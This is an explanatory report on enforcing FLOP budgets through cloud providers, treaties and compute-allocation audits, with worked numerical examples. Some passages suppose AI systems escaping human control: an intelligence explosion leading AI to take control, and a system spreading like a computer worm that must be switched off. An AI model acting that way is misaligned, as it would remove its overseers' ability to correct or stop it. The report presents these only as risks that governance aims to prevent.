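# Enforcing FLOP budgets through centralised allocation of cloud compute

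## What a FLOP budget is and why cloud providers could enforce one

A FLOP budget is a binding limit on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) that someone may use to train or run artificial intelligence. A floating-point operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The limit may apply to one training run, one developer or a group of developers. Several groups that fear catastrophe from the most capable AI systems have proposed such limits, usually as part of an international agreement. Many developers rent their computing power from cloud companies, which could enforce these limits because they already decide who gets machines, record how long each customer uses them and can cut a customer off.

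### Operations, chips and rented machines

People in this field use "compute" for both the machines and the work the machines do. FLOP measures the work as a total number of operations, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, compares FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s the car's speed. If *n* chips each sustain *r* operations per second for *t* seconds, they perform *n* × *r* × *t* operations in total. For example, if each chip sustains 10^15 operations per second (a round figure for illustration), ten thousand chips perform 10^25 operations in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days. One thousand chips would need almost four months.

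*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) defines an "AI chip" as a high-end chip built for data centres and designed for AI, which excludes the graphics cards in gaming computers. A cluster is a set of these chips that works as a single system, normally in one building with very fast links between the chips. Clusters are industrial in scale. One that Amazon's cloud business announced in 2023 had 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which Sastry and colleagues estimate draw more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling.

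Developers use these machines for training and inference. In training, a developer passes a very large amount of data through a model and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its weights, until its predictions improve. This takes a great deal of compute in a concentrated period. Later refinements, such as fine-tuning the model on a narrower set of examples, usually take much less. Inference means running the finished model to produce outputs. A single answer takes very little compute, but a popular service answers millions of people, and the total can exceed the compute used in training. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates from Nvidia and Amazon, now several years old, that put inference at 80 to 90 per cent of the AI work on their machines. A budget for training alone would therefore leave out most AI computing, while a budget that also covered inference would count a busy chatbot and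 a new frontier model against the same limit.

A customer sends a job to the provider's data centre, and the provider runs it and bills by the chip-hour, meaning one chip for one hour. Developers rent because a large cluster costs so much to build and because big operators run them more cheaply, as Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) explain in *Governing Through the Cloud*. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominated the market outside China when Sastry and colleagues surveyed it. The roles of provider and developer often overlap. Google also develops its own models, and Meta owns the data centres it uses. Heim and colleagues therefore count a firm's in-house computing division as a compute provider too, since a developer could otherwise escape the rules by calling its use internal.

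### Thresholds, budgets and caps

The best-known number in AI regulation, the EU AI Act's 10^25 FLOP, is a compute threshold rather than a budget. Crossing it brings duties, but a developer that meets them may carry on to 10^26. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the official online text, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which places it in the class of models with systemic risk. The developer must then notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks, according to the recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces as *Recital 112*. It may also contest the classification by showing that the model's capabilities do not justify it, as Technology's Legal Edge reported in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

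A FLOP budget prohibits computation beyond a set number of operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah et al., 2025) proposes that a governing body set such limits and that tamper-resistant hardware enforce them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), which compares eight sets of proposals, lists this one with a prohibition above 10^25 FLOP. The EU uses the same threshold, but only requires developers who reach it to file a notice, whereas developers under this regime would have to stop. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes a version that works through cloud providers instead of hardware, in which the United States could sell chips to foreign cloud companies on condition that they supply no more than a fixed number of operations to non-American customers.

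A capacity cap limits how much computing power someone may hold or rent at one time. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 proposal by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, includes a cap of 10^19 FLOP/s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. That equals the computing power of ten thousand of the illustrative chips above. Because the cap sets no total, a developer who obeyed it and ran the chips without pause could still perform 10^25 operations in under twelve days, and about thirty times as many in a year. A budget limits the total but not the speed, so the developer could use it up in a week or a decade.

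A provider can apply a cap knowing only what the customer is renting today, but enforcing a budget requires a running total of the customer's compute use, kept for months across different jobs and continued if the customer changes provider.

### Why compute, of all things

Sastry and colleagues think that regulating AI by what people do with it, as governments do with most products, would fail for the gravest risks. A finished model runs on relatively few chips, so its copies are hard to find, and thieves or hostile states may obtain the weights. Some harms also depend little on how widely a model is used. If one copy helps somebody design a pathogen, the design can spread without the model. They conclude that governments must also watch development, which means watching the data, algorithms, skilled people and compute that go into it. The case for choosing compute rests on four claims about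 it.

**The strongest models need a great deal of compute.** According to data in Sastry and colleagues, the compute used to train notable AI systems doubled about every six months from 2010 and grew some 350 million-fold in thirteen years. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two years or more, so developers made up the difference by buying many more chips. They had reason to, because researchers have found regular "scaling laws", by which a model's prediction error falls smoothly as compute, data and model size increase together.

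Particular skills improve less predictably with compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reports that early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 could barely do arithmetic, while those trained with more than about 2 × 10^22 FLOP suddenly could. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. A FLOP limit therefore restricts something only loosely correlated with dangerous ability. Some specialised models may do harm with little compute, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute that any given ability requires.

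**Compute can be measured.** Inspectors can count chips, manufacturers publish their speeds, and cloud companies must log chip-hours to bill customers. Nobody can measure a research team's talent in a comparable way. However, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that there is no agreed standard for what to count. Most estimates of training compute cover only the final large run, whereas the EU's definition, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111*, also includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Under a threshold, this ambiguity creates disputes about whether a developer must notify the regulator, but under a budget it changes how much the developer may do, because any experiment outside the definition doesn't count towards the limit.

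**A chip's owner can keep others from using it.** Chips are physical, and two customers cannot use the same chip time. Whoever holds a chip controls its power and network connection. Algorithms and weights are harder to control because copying them costs almost nothing and the original owner cannot take the copies back. For example, the US government tried and failed to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s.

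Cloud enforcement depends on this claim more than on the others, and the claim is well supported. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes account suspensions and chip rationing by cloud companies as deployable today. It also identifies two large gaps: customers can move to a provider in a laxer country, and the method does not cover chips that a developer owns and houses itself. Cutting off compute prevents the next training run but cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded.

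**Few firms supply the hardware.** One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced processors, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside them. Koopmanschap and Barten still describe the supply chain this way in 2026. A cloud regime depends on the firms that rent out chips, so concentration among the firms that make them helps only indirectly, by letting governments attach conditions to chip sales. Under the export condition in Avellar and Grunewald, a cloud company that wanted the chips would have to accept the limit on the compute it supplied. If other manufacturers caught up, the condition would be much less effective.

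Sastry and colleagues describe three powers that a government might gain through compute. Visibility is knowing who is developing and running advanced AI. Allocation is influencing who gets to develop what by changing who gets compute. Enforcement is preventing or responding to violations of the rules. A FLOP budget in the cloud requires all three, since the authority must see how much compute each customer uses, decide how much each may have and cut customers off when they reach their limit. They describe a similar idea, "digital norm enforcement", in which regulators limit total use and cloud companies apply the limit. The nineteen authors disagree about which of their suggested mechanisms would be desirable, so they present the idea as an option rather than a recommendation.

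Other private firms already have this kind of public duty. Heim and colleagues point to airlines, which check passengers' identities and refuse boarding, and to banks, which keep records and block illicit payments. They see cloud companies similarly keeping records, verifying what customers are doing and, in some cases, enforcing rules. Their scheme mainly checks compliance with other AI rules. A budget would go further, because it could require a provider to turn away a paying customer who had done nothing wrong but had used up their allowance.

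### How central is "centralised"?

In the loosest arrangement, competing private providers all apply the same public rule, and each monitors only its own customers. Sastry and colleagues would have the regulator, rather than the companies, decide who qualifies for access, because a company that earns money from every chip-hour has a motive to be lenient. The more serious weakness is that no provider sees a developer's total use. If the budget is 10^25 FLOP and a developer buys 9 × 10^24 from each of four providers, it uses 3.6 times its budget without exceeding the limit at any one of them.

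A shared ledger addresses this. The providers remain separate businesses but report each customer's use to a common record, where someone adds up the entries. Avellar and Grunewald think compute limits would probably need an information-sharing platform of this kind. They model it on the arrangements American financial institutions use to warn each other about suspicious customers. A developer that rents through four shell companies would appear in the ledger as four developers, so the ledger also needs know-your-customer checks, in which the provider establishes who a customer is and who owns it.

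In the most centralised arrangement, one public or international body runs the machines. Sastry and colleagues discuss a "compute reserve", in which one or more governments would buy most or all of the leading AI chips at market prices and then resell them or lease out time on them. The choice is crucial for a FLOP budget because the body can meter every job itself only if it leases. They also consider a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, in which states would share the cost of a large common cluster. Such a project could budget the work done on its own machines, but it would not limit anyone who could still rent elsewhere.

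A single operator would stop buyers from evading a budget by splitting purchases between providers, but it has serious drawbacks. The same paper warns that a reserve could give too much power to its member states or the officials in charge, and that chips lose value while in stock. If split purchases are the main worry, a shared ledger looks like the more proportionate remedy, because it centralises the counting without moving the data centres.

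### The work any such system must do

Whichever arrangement a government chose, somebody would have to perform five tasks:

1. **Set the budget.** An authority fixes a number of operations and the period it covers, and defines which operations count towards it.
2. **Divide it.** Where the limit covers a group of developers, each needs a share, and the providers need to know what the shares are.
3. **Count use.** Providers convert their records of chips and hours into operations, and someone adds up the totals for each customer across all of them.
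4. **Identify the work.** If the budget covers only training, the provider must tell training from inference, preferably without reading the customer's code or data.
5. **Stop it.** The provider refuses further capacity or ends the job when the account reaches its limit. It has to act while the run is still going, because a cut-off that arrives a day late leaves the developer with a finished model.

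## Who would set the budget and who would enforce it

Someone has to set a FLOP budget and someone has to enforce it, and these need not be the same people. Under some proposals, a regulator would set the budget and cloud companies would enforce it. Under others, an international council would do both. The most recent proposals rely on auditors who check how each AI company divides up its own machines. The differences are clearest when a developer asks to train a model with twice as many operations as its budget allows.

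### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues would leave rule-making to government and give compute providers four roles. As a securer, a provider protects its data centres and networks so that thieves cannot steal a customer's model weights, algorithms or data, and attackers cannot disable a model that many other services depend on. As a record keeper, it stores limited, high-level information, such as how much compute each customer has used, so that officials can follow trends in AI development and trace an incident to a real company.

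As a verifier, the provider checks who its customers are and whether their jobs match what they have told the authorities. For example, it can look for signs of large training runs that developers have not reported. As an enforcer, it restricts access for customers who break the rules. It might turn away a developer without a licence, decline to host an unlicensed model or switch off a system that is spreading like a computer worm. A FLOP budget depends most obviously on records, verification and enforcement, but security matters too, because anyone who steals a finished model can use it without doing the training run that the budget was meant to prevent.

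Under a FLOP budget, the government would set the limit, and the cloud provider would control the chips, do the first round of checking and refuse service. The state would impose any penalty beyond the loss of service. Cloud companies already have some similar public duties. Heim and colleagues point to laws that require them to detect and report child sexual abuse material, and to anti-terrorism laws that may require them to restrict extremist content.

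When the developer asks for its double-sized run, the provider can estimate the size from the chips and hours requested, see that it exceeds what the regulator has approved, and refuse. But the provider cannot set the budget itself. If no law sets a limit, the run goes ahead and the provider only records it.

Enforcement by cloud providers is weakest where the provider and the developer are the same firm or close partners. In 2024 Heim and colleagues gave OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft and Anthropic's ties to Amazon and Google as examples. A manager in Google's cloud division might have to refuse compute to Google's own researchers, and someone outside the company would need to check that it was actually withheld.

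### A national regulator with a hard cap

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay published by the Future of Life Institute, proposes two legal caps for every country that hosts AI systems. The first would limit the total compute used to produce any model's output, including training, to 10^27 FLOP. The second would limit the speed at which any model runs to 10^20 FLOP/s. The first cap applies to each model, not to each company, so a developer could legally train ten models with 9 × 10^26 FLOP each, provided it did not build one from another.

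The essay's *Appendixes* describe how the United States might begin. The executive branch would ask companies to halt any new run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. The request would cover every company that is based in the US, does business there or uses chips made there. Within about a year, developers would have to register every run above 10^25 FLOP with a federal agency, and whoever holds the hardware would report the total computation performed on it. Later, the US, China and other countries that manufacture advanced chips would create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. The limits it agreed with its members would be legally binding in each member country.

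Clusters capable of at least 10^18 FLOP/s (about a thousand H100 chips, by Aguirre's estimate) would also need regular permission to keep running. A remote "governor" would receive requests for more computation, along with data on the machines' activity. It could license a fixed number of hours or operations, after which the chips would stop until it granted more. Aguirre expects the company that sold the chips to be the governor by default, though the system could require signatures from several governors so that none could act alone. Because the chips themselves would enforce the limit, a cloud company would mostly report totals and pass on requests.

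Courts would impose the penalties. Aguirre would make developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems strictly liable, so they would pay for any harm even if the victim couldn't prove fault. Executives would be personally liable for gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases, and judges could order dangerous work to stop. Developers could avoid strict liability by staying below the caps by a factor of ten or more.

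The double-sized run, at 2 × 10^27 FLOP, would be refused outright. The *Appendixes* sort AI systems into five risk tiers. In the fourth, which covers artificial general intelligence (AGI), a developer may train a system once a national authority has approved its safety and security plan. Anything over either cap falls into the fifth tier, which is banned, whatever the safety plan, until countries jointly agree to lift the ban. In the opening phase, however, the cap is only a request from the American government, which may withdraw it if other countries refuse to follow.

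*A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, also relies on national regulators but gives cloud companies a larger role. ControlAI, the campaign group behind it, explains in a briefing that cloud providers and data centres operating above 10^17 FLOP/s would need a compute licence. A hundred chips running at 10^15 FLOP/s each would reach that level. To hold the licence, a provider would have to track its hardware and carry out know-your-customer checks. Companies that build applications on an approved model would need a separate licence, which they would get automatically if their changes did not make the model significantly more capable. The regulator would therefore have leverage over both the developer and the cloud company in the double-sized run, since both would need licences.

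### An international regime

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* compares controlling compute to collecting income tax. A legislature writes the tax code, employers withhold tax before paying wages, and auditors later look for evasion. For AI, a national regulator or treaty body would set compute quotas, cloud companies and the chips themselves would block any use above those quotas, and inspectors would audit the records.

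Some of the withholding would happen inside the chip. The authority would license each chip for a finite number of operations, and software built into the chip would shut it down or slow it severely once the allowance ran out. Renewal could normally be automatic, but the authority could refuse it if, for instance, somebody had moved the chip to a prohibited country. Cloud companies would handle the rest. Above a set level of compute, they would verify each customer's identity, record what the project was for, log its compute use and deny access to anyone unverified. Providers that neglected these duties would face fines, then bans and possibly criminal prosecution. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite as a precedent the US Treasury's $1.3 billion fine against TD Bank in 2024 for failures in its customer checks.

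If a developer attempted the double-sized run, its chips would stop halfway and it would have to request a larger allowance. It might avoid the request by using twice as many chips, each within its own allowance, or by splitting the run into smaller jobs. The paper acknowledges that splitting could defeat caps on individual chips and suggests either limiting cluster size or using central licence servers, though the servers would bring back the shared ledger.

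In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a treaty to stop anyone building AI substantially smarter than humans at all mental tasks until researchers know how to do it safely. The group thinks that could take decades. An Executive Council would be in charge, with the United States and China as its first members. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. Smaller runs would need neither.

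The treaty would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the machines, because remote methods of checking them are immature. They would check whether chips were running existing models or training new ones, and whether approved runs used only permitted techniques. Cloud companies could keep serving existing models from these facilities, but the United States and China would each verify compliance themselves, so neither would have to rely on a company's assurances.

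Under this treaty, a developer could not get approval for a run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP unless the Council raised the limit for everybody. If a government let the run proceed anyway, the other members would begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions and could escalate to disrupting the project. This punishment is more severe than any other model's because a treaty must restrain states as well as companies.

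### A joint public project

*A Narrow Path* goes beyond licensing. In Aguirre's summary, it would channel all frontier AI development through a single international entity, supervised by strong international institutions. Aguirre endorses the idea but expects it to need even more political will than his own plan. The proposal in *A Narrow Path* resembles the "CERN for AI" that Sastry and colleagues discuss, except that nobody outside the project could train a frontier model.

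If the project owned its machines, member states would set the total compute budget, the managers would divide it among research teams, and the supervising institutions would check their work. Governments would still have to find and prosecute anyone who trained a frontier model elsewhere.

To do the double-sized run, a team then asks the managers for more compute, which they can provide by taking hours from another team. No supplier would profit from the extra chip-hours, and no customer can threaten to go to a competitor. But the managers, who enforce the budget, also want the project to succeed, so they benefit from exceeding it. The limit would hold only if the supervisors could veto a run before it started.

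Scher and colleagues have a more basic doubt about pooling the work, which is that nobody yet knows how to make a very advanced AI share human values, and an international body wouldn't either. Pooling would end the race between companies but would not solve this problem. They mention a globally monitored development project only as one possible condition for eventually lifting the ban they propose.

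### Auditors inside AI companies

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. A week later, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published the newest proposal. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) describes four ways the government could require American companies to pace their development.

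The simplest option is a temporary halt to improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies spend all their compute on serving customers. The next simplest is to require companies to devote, for example, at least 70 per cent of their compute to outside customers and at least 25 per cent to safety research, leaving at most 5 per cent for everything else, including training better models. Outside auditors with extensive access to the companies would check the shares. Each company would also have to publish nearly all the code and results from its safety share, so if it misused that share to improve its products, its competitors would get the improvements too. The auditors would therefore not have to judge whether each experiment concerned safety.

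An alternative to the minimums is to bar companies from automating their research with any model that finished training less than, perhaps, nine months earlier. The fourth option is a ceiling on risk, such as a one per cent chance of existential catastrophe per month, with outside specialists assessing each company. Lifland and colleagues regard the risk ceiling as the ideal but also the hardest to run competently.

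By November the group had settled on auditing as the first step. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that AI companies regularly report what they use their compute for and that outside auditors verify the reports. He argues that almost any plan to slow AI, short of switching off the chips, needs something like this. A company can evade a limit by mislabelling work that auditors see or by doing forbidden work on machines they don't see, and a verified account of all its compute addresses both problems.

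Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe the procedure on the proposal's own website:

1. **Log.** The company enters every job in a database with its type, its user, the kind of chip and the chip-hours. For research jobs, it also records the code and data.
2. **Classify.** Staff and AI systems separate work that makes models more capable from other work. The company converts different chips to a common unit and estimates how much capacity stood idle.
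3. **Disclose.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the shares, its method and an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classed as not advancing capabilities.
4. **Verify.** An outside auditor checks the disclosure.

Once the figures for compute use are credible, a company or a government can change the allocation. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), the blog version of the proposal, describes an illustrative company that starts with 64 per cent of its compute on capabilities research and 19 per cent on serving customers. After reallocation, capabilities research gets 19 per cent and serving customers gets 51 per cent. The shares for research that does not advance capabilities and for detecting misuse each rise from 4 to 11 per cent.

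Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself, by one year. No such explosion has ever happened, and they are not very confident in any detail of the plan. They think a year would most likely be too little to prevent AI systems from taking control, and they would use it to set up a more durable regime. One of the two regimes they name is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's international agreement.

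A percentage limits operations only indirectly. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips that each sustain 10^15 operations per second. Fifteen per cent of that capacity yields about 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP in a year, nearly half of Aguirre's cap. If the company had ten times as many chips, its allowance would be ten times as large.

In this model, the company could still do the double-sized run, but would have to fit it within its 15 per cent by taking longer over it or giving up other experiments. If it used 30 per cent instead, the next disclosure ought to show it, though a run of a few days might have finished by then. The disclosed figures might also be inaccurate. Dean and Larsen think that the basic procedure would not withstand the pressure of a real slowdown, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If that means 6 per cent of the company's total compute, a company reporting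 15 per cent might be using 21, two-fifths more than the cap allows. Where a company rents its machines, auditors could compare its log with the cloud provider's bills, which would at least reveal missing chip-hours.

### The numbers compared

Koopmanschap and Barten found specific limits in only four of the eight proposals they compared. The other four concentrate on verification.

| Proposal | Training ban above | Training under supervision above | Speed ban above | Hardware under supervision above |
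|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP, or 10^23 for later refinement of a model | 10^22 FLOP | none given | 16 H100 chips |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^17 FLOP/s |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^18 FLOP/s |

"Supervision" covers several different duties. Aguirre would require registration at 10^25 FLOP and the governor's permission at 10^18 FLOP/s. Scher and colleagues' treaty would require chips beyond the sixteenth to be moved to a monitored building. The first row needs a larger qualification, because Koopmanschap and Barten list 10^25 FLOP as a strict ban, while the earlier paper, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, mentions it as an example of the ceilings that regulatory proposals cite and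 says that crossing it would trigger closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap co-wrote both papers and may well know what the earlier one was meant to say, but its text does not commit the regime to that number.

The strictest ban sets its limit at 10^24 FLOP, a thousand times lower than the loosest. Scher and colleagues, who propose the strictest, cite training estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two models they considered close to the frontier in late 2025. Under their treaty, DeepSeek-R1's training would have had to stop a quarter of the way through, and gpt-oss-120B's a fifth of the way through. Both models would fit under a limit of 10^25 FLOP, and each used half a per cent or less of what Aguirre would allow. He chose 10^27 FLOP because it exceeded the compute of any system trained by then. His cap is meant to block a runaway to superintelligence,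 and he accepts that it probably would not prevent an AGI capable of serious social disruption.

A fixed FLOP cap allows more capable models as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that these improvements cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^27 FLOP today would need less than 10^24 in six and a half years. *Taking control* (2023) proposed a multinational institution with a global cap of 10^24 FLOP, which it described as around the size of ChatGPT. Scher and colleagues chose the same figure two years later. If the trend held, 10^24 FLOP could by then do what had taken about 9 × 10^24 in 2023.

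Who can revise the limit matters as much as who first sets it. Aguirre would let the international agency raise or lower the limit. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a regular expert panel that could lower it whenever a new model matched earlier performance with less compute. Scher and colleagues doubt that revision alone would be enough, because the limit would eventually fall to a level that home computers could reach. They would also ban research that makes frontier AI more capable, including research into more efficient algorithms.

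Lifland addresses the same problem with a cap on all capabilities research instead of a ban on a field of study. If a government delays only large training runs, researchers keep improving their algorithms, and the unused improvements could cause a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumes. The cap also covers the experiments that produce those improvements. It is milder than a research ban, but it requires auditors to know what far more of a company's chips are doing.

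### How few treaties rely on cloud companies

Koopmanschap and Barten also recorded which enforcement methods appear in each of the eight proposals. Only two, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* and *A Narrow Path*, include know-your-customer checks by compute providers. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations. Five require reports of compute use, and four require an authority's approval before training.

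The count somewhat understates the role of cloud companies. Aguirre's custodians, who report the computation done on their hardware, would often be cloud companies, and Scher and colleagues would restrict cloud access for countries outside the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten also chose only proposals for international agreements, leaving out domestic schemes such as Heim and colleagues'.

Scher and colleagues expect the United States and China each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Neither government would accept records from a company that answers to the other. This problem largely disappears within one country, because the regulator can inspect the provider, demand its records and fine it for lying. Cloud enforcement therefore suits a national budget much better than a treaty between rivals, who would want to send their own inspectors.

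### Legitimacy, capture and concentrated power

A hard cap will sometimes block a harmless model that exceeds it and allow a dangerous one that stays below it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using a compute threshold to trigger closer scrutiny, not as an end in itself. Aguirre concedes that a compute limit is a blunt tool, so he adds liability and safety rules below the cap. He defends the cap by arguing that rival countries can verify only a clear limit. Scher and colleagues add that nobody knows how much compute produces a dangerous system, so waiting for evidence of danger could mean waiting too long.

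A clear number also gives companies less to argue about. Lifland and colleagues admit that their preferred risk ceiling would be less robust to a malicious or incompetent government than their simpler options, because it depends on subjective judgement. This is a good reason to begin with a crude rule. But a limit that must fall every year to stay effective gives companies a new chance to lobby at each revision, and they can also lobby over which operations count.

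Each model has a weak point. If the chip seller acts as governor, a company with commercial interests decides whose machines keep running, which Aguirre would address by requiring several signatures. *A Narrow Path* depends on national regulators who are independent of politicians, which is hard to imagine in a one-party state. In the auditing model, the company being checked supplies the logs. Dean and Larsen list deception by executives among the remaining risks, along with conspiracies unknown to the leadership. They would first include the disclosures in the safety framework that companies publish under SB 53, a Californian AI law, then move them as soon as possible into financial reports or another channel where false statements carry real liability. They expect directors who are afraid of signing a false statement to examine their own companies more closely.

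Another problem is that the Executive Council would govern an agreement meant for the whole world with only two countries voting at first. Scher and colleagues argue that this reflects where frontier AI development takes place and keeps the rules easy to change. The Council could admit other powerful states. Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join out of concern about the risks or in return for security and access to AI infrastructure, and they would consider sanctions against those that refuse. Other governments might comply for these reasons, but the reasons do not give them a say in the limit, and a country that had no part in the race could reasonably resent a ban on catching up.

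Scher and colleagues also concede that an authoritarian government could abuse centralised AI infrastructure, monitored training and lists of researchers. They would reduce the danger with multilateral control, narrowly defined powers and transparency. Their main reply is that the alternative is worse, because a private company will probably build superintelligence and one to ten people might then control it. That comparison persuades only people who already expect superintelligence, since anyone who thinks it is distant or impossible will see new surveillance powers with little to justify them. It also assumes that somebody could control such a system, whereas the main argument for the treaty is that probably nobody could.

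Aguirre acknowledges that, within a single country, his plan would look much like nationalising computing. He considers it far safer than merging governments with leading AI companies, which would nationalise the AI systems themselves. Officials could also see only information about the machines' activity, without access to anyone's models or data. He is right that controlling how much compute companies use gives a government less power than controlling their models. But a government that can withhold permission can still decide which companies get to train, even without seeing their work.

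## How a fixed amount of compute would be divided

Once an authority has fixed a total number of operations for a group of developers, it must decide how many each may use. Governments have solved versions of this problem for carbon emissions, radio spectrum and time on public supercomputers, and the proposals for AI mostly borrow from those solutions.

An example shows how far the methods differ. Suppose one unit is 10^25 FLOP, and three firms used 60, 30 and 10 units last year. The authority wants to cut the total from 100 units to 90, and a new firm that trained nothing last year wants 15 units this year.

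### Past use and equal shares

The easiest rule to administer starts from what each firm did before. Economists call it grandfathering:

allowance = reduction factor × baseline use

With a factor of 0.9, the three firms receive 54, 27 and 9 units, a total of 90. The new firm has a baseline of zero, so it receives nothing, however good its plans are.

Established firms may accept this rule fairly readily because each loses the same proportion. But a firm that expects a budget in two years has a reason to run its chips hard now to raise its baseline. The authority can prevent this by choosing a baseline period that ended before it announced the scheme. It also needs accurate records. If all three firms overstated their past use by a fifth, their allowances would total 108 units, more than they really used, and the budget would restrict nobody. The EU's carbon market began with a similar mistake.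 *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (Christoph, 2026) describes how regulators issued too many permits and the price crashed. They later tightened the cap, and the emissions it covers have fallen by roughly 47 per cent.

A ten per cent cut in compute may slow AI progress by less than ten per cent. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) builds an economic model of one AI company and assumes that the pace of its capabilities research rises with the square root of the compute spent on it. On this assumption, cutting that compute by ten per cent slows the research by about five per cent, and an authority would have to remove three-quarters of the compute to halve the pace.

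Equal shares would treat the new firm much better. Each of the four firms would get 22.5 units, more than the new firm asked for and more than twice what the smallest firm used last year. The largest firm would lose over 60 per cent of its compute. An AI permit proposal published in January 2026 rejects equal shares for this reason. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and would have to turn customers away if it got the same allowance as Harvey AI, a much smaller company. Equal shares would also give firms a reason to register subsidiaries and collect an allowance for each.

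### Shares based on efficiency

The January 2026 scheme is a form of cap-and-trade, in which a government issues a limited number of permits and lets companies buy and sell them. Its designers want to make AI more efficient and sustainable, and they would cap inference only. They fear that a cap covering AI development as well would be harsh, unrealistic and bad for research. Their permits, which they call AI Allowances, would therefore leave the training of frontier models unrestricted, and a company short of permits might even move chips from serving customers to training. The scheme is useful for a FLOP budget mainly because it contains a worked-out rule for dividing permits:

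*A* = *O* × *B* × *C*

*A* is a company's allowance, which it receives free. *O* is its output, measured as the number of operations it performs. *B* is a benchmark for the power needed per operation, and *C* is an "assistance factor", normally 1. A regulator could raise *C* for a company that uses clean energy or might otherwise move abroad, and lower it for one that broke the rules last year or abused a monopoly. The allowance is an amount of power, so the number of operations it covers, *F*, depends on the power the company actually needs per operation, *E*:

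*F* = *A* / *E*

Suppose the largest firm in the example needs 20 per cent more power per operation than the benchmark, while the other two established firms match it. With *C* at 1, the largest firm's allowance covers 60 / 1.2 = 50 units and the others' cover 30 and 10, for a total of 90. If the largest firm then improves its machines to match the benchmark, the same allowance covers 60 units and the total returns to 100. An environmental regulator would count this as a success because the firm does more work with the same electricity, but a regulator trying to limit computation would have missed its target.

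Under the designers' formulas, total FLOP need not fall when the benchmark does. If every company halves its power per operation and the regulator halves the benchmark, *A* halves but *F* stays the same. The designers nevertheless conclude that total FLOP will fall each year, because they expect the benchmark to fall as companies become more efficient. The rule may also encourage companies to use more compute. The EU adjusts its free carbon permits using a two-year rolling average of output. If an AI regulator did the same, a company that performed more operations this year would receive a larger allowance later.

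The designers also offer a mathematical proof that their system reduces computation. They assume that a company's error rate falls as 1/*x*^*k* when it uses *x* operations, that each operation costs a constant amount *a*, and that the company balances the two. Without a cap, it chooses

*x* = (*k* / *a*)^(1/(*k*+1))

With permits trading at a price *b*, every operation also uses up a permit that the company could have sold, so it chooses

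*x* = (*k* / (*a* + *b*))^(1/(*k*+1))

Since *b* is positive, the second number is always smaller. For example, if *k* is 1 and both *a* and *b* are 0.01, the company's use falls from 10 units to about 7.1.

The proof is correct, but it depends on a permit price that the designers assume. The size of the company's allowance does not appear in the second formula, so the reduction comes entirely from the price. In a real market, if the government issued more permits than companies wanted, the price would fall to zero and so would the reduction. The model also leaves out revenue from customers, competition between companies, cheating and the saving of permits for later years.

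The result that companies can end up better off under the cap also needs careful interpretation. In the numerical case above, a company gains only if it receives more than about 8.3 units of permits, of which it would use 7.1 and sell the rest. But if all companies were alike, they would all be trying to sell and none would be buying, so the gains to efficient companies have to come from less efficient ones.

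### Auctions

An authority could also limit total compute and let the market divide it. Sastry and colleagues consider a crude version, a "compute quota" on the number of AI chips that manufacturers may produce each year. They expect it to raise prices, which would hurt those who already struggle to afford compute, and to provoke lasting opposition from chipmakers. The government would also not control who got the chips, except by pricing some buyers out.

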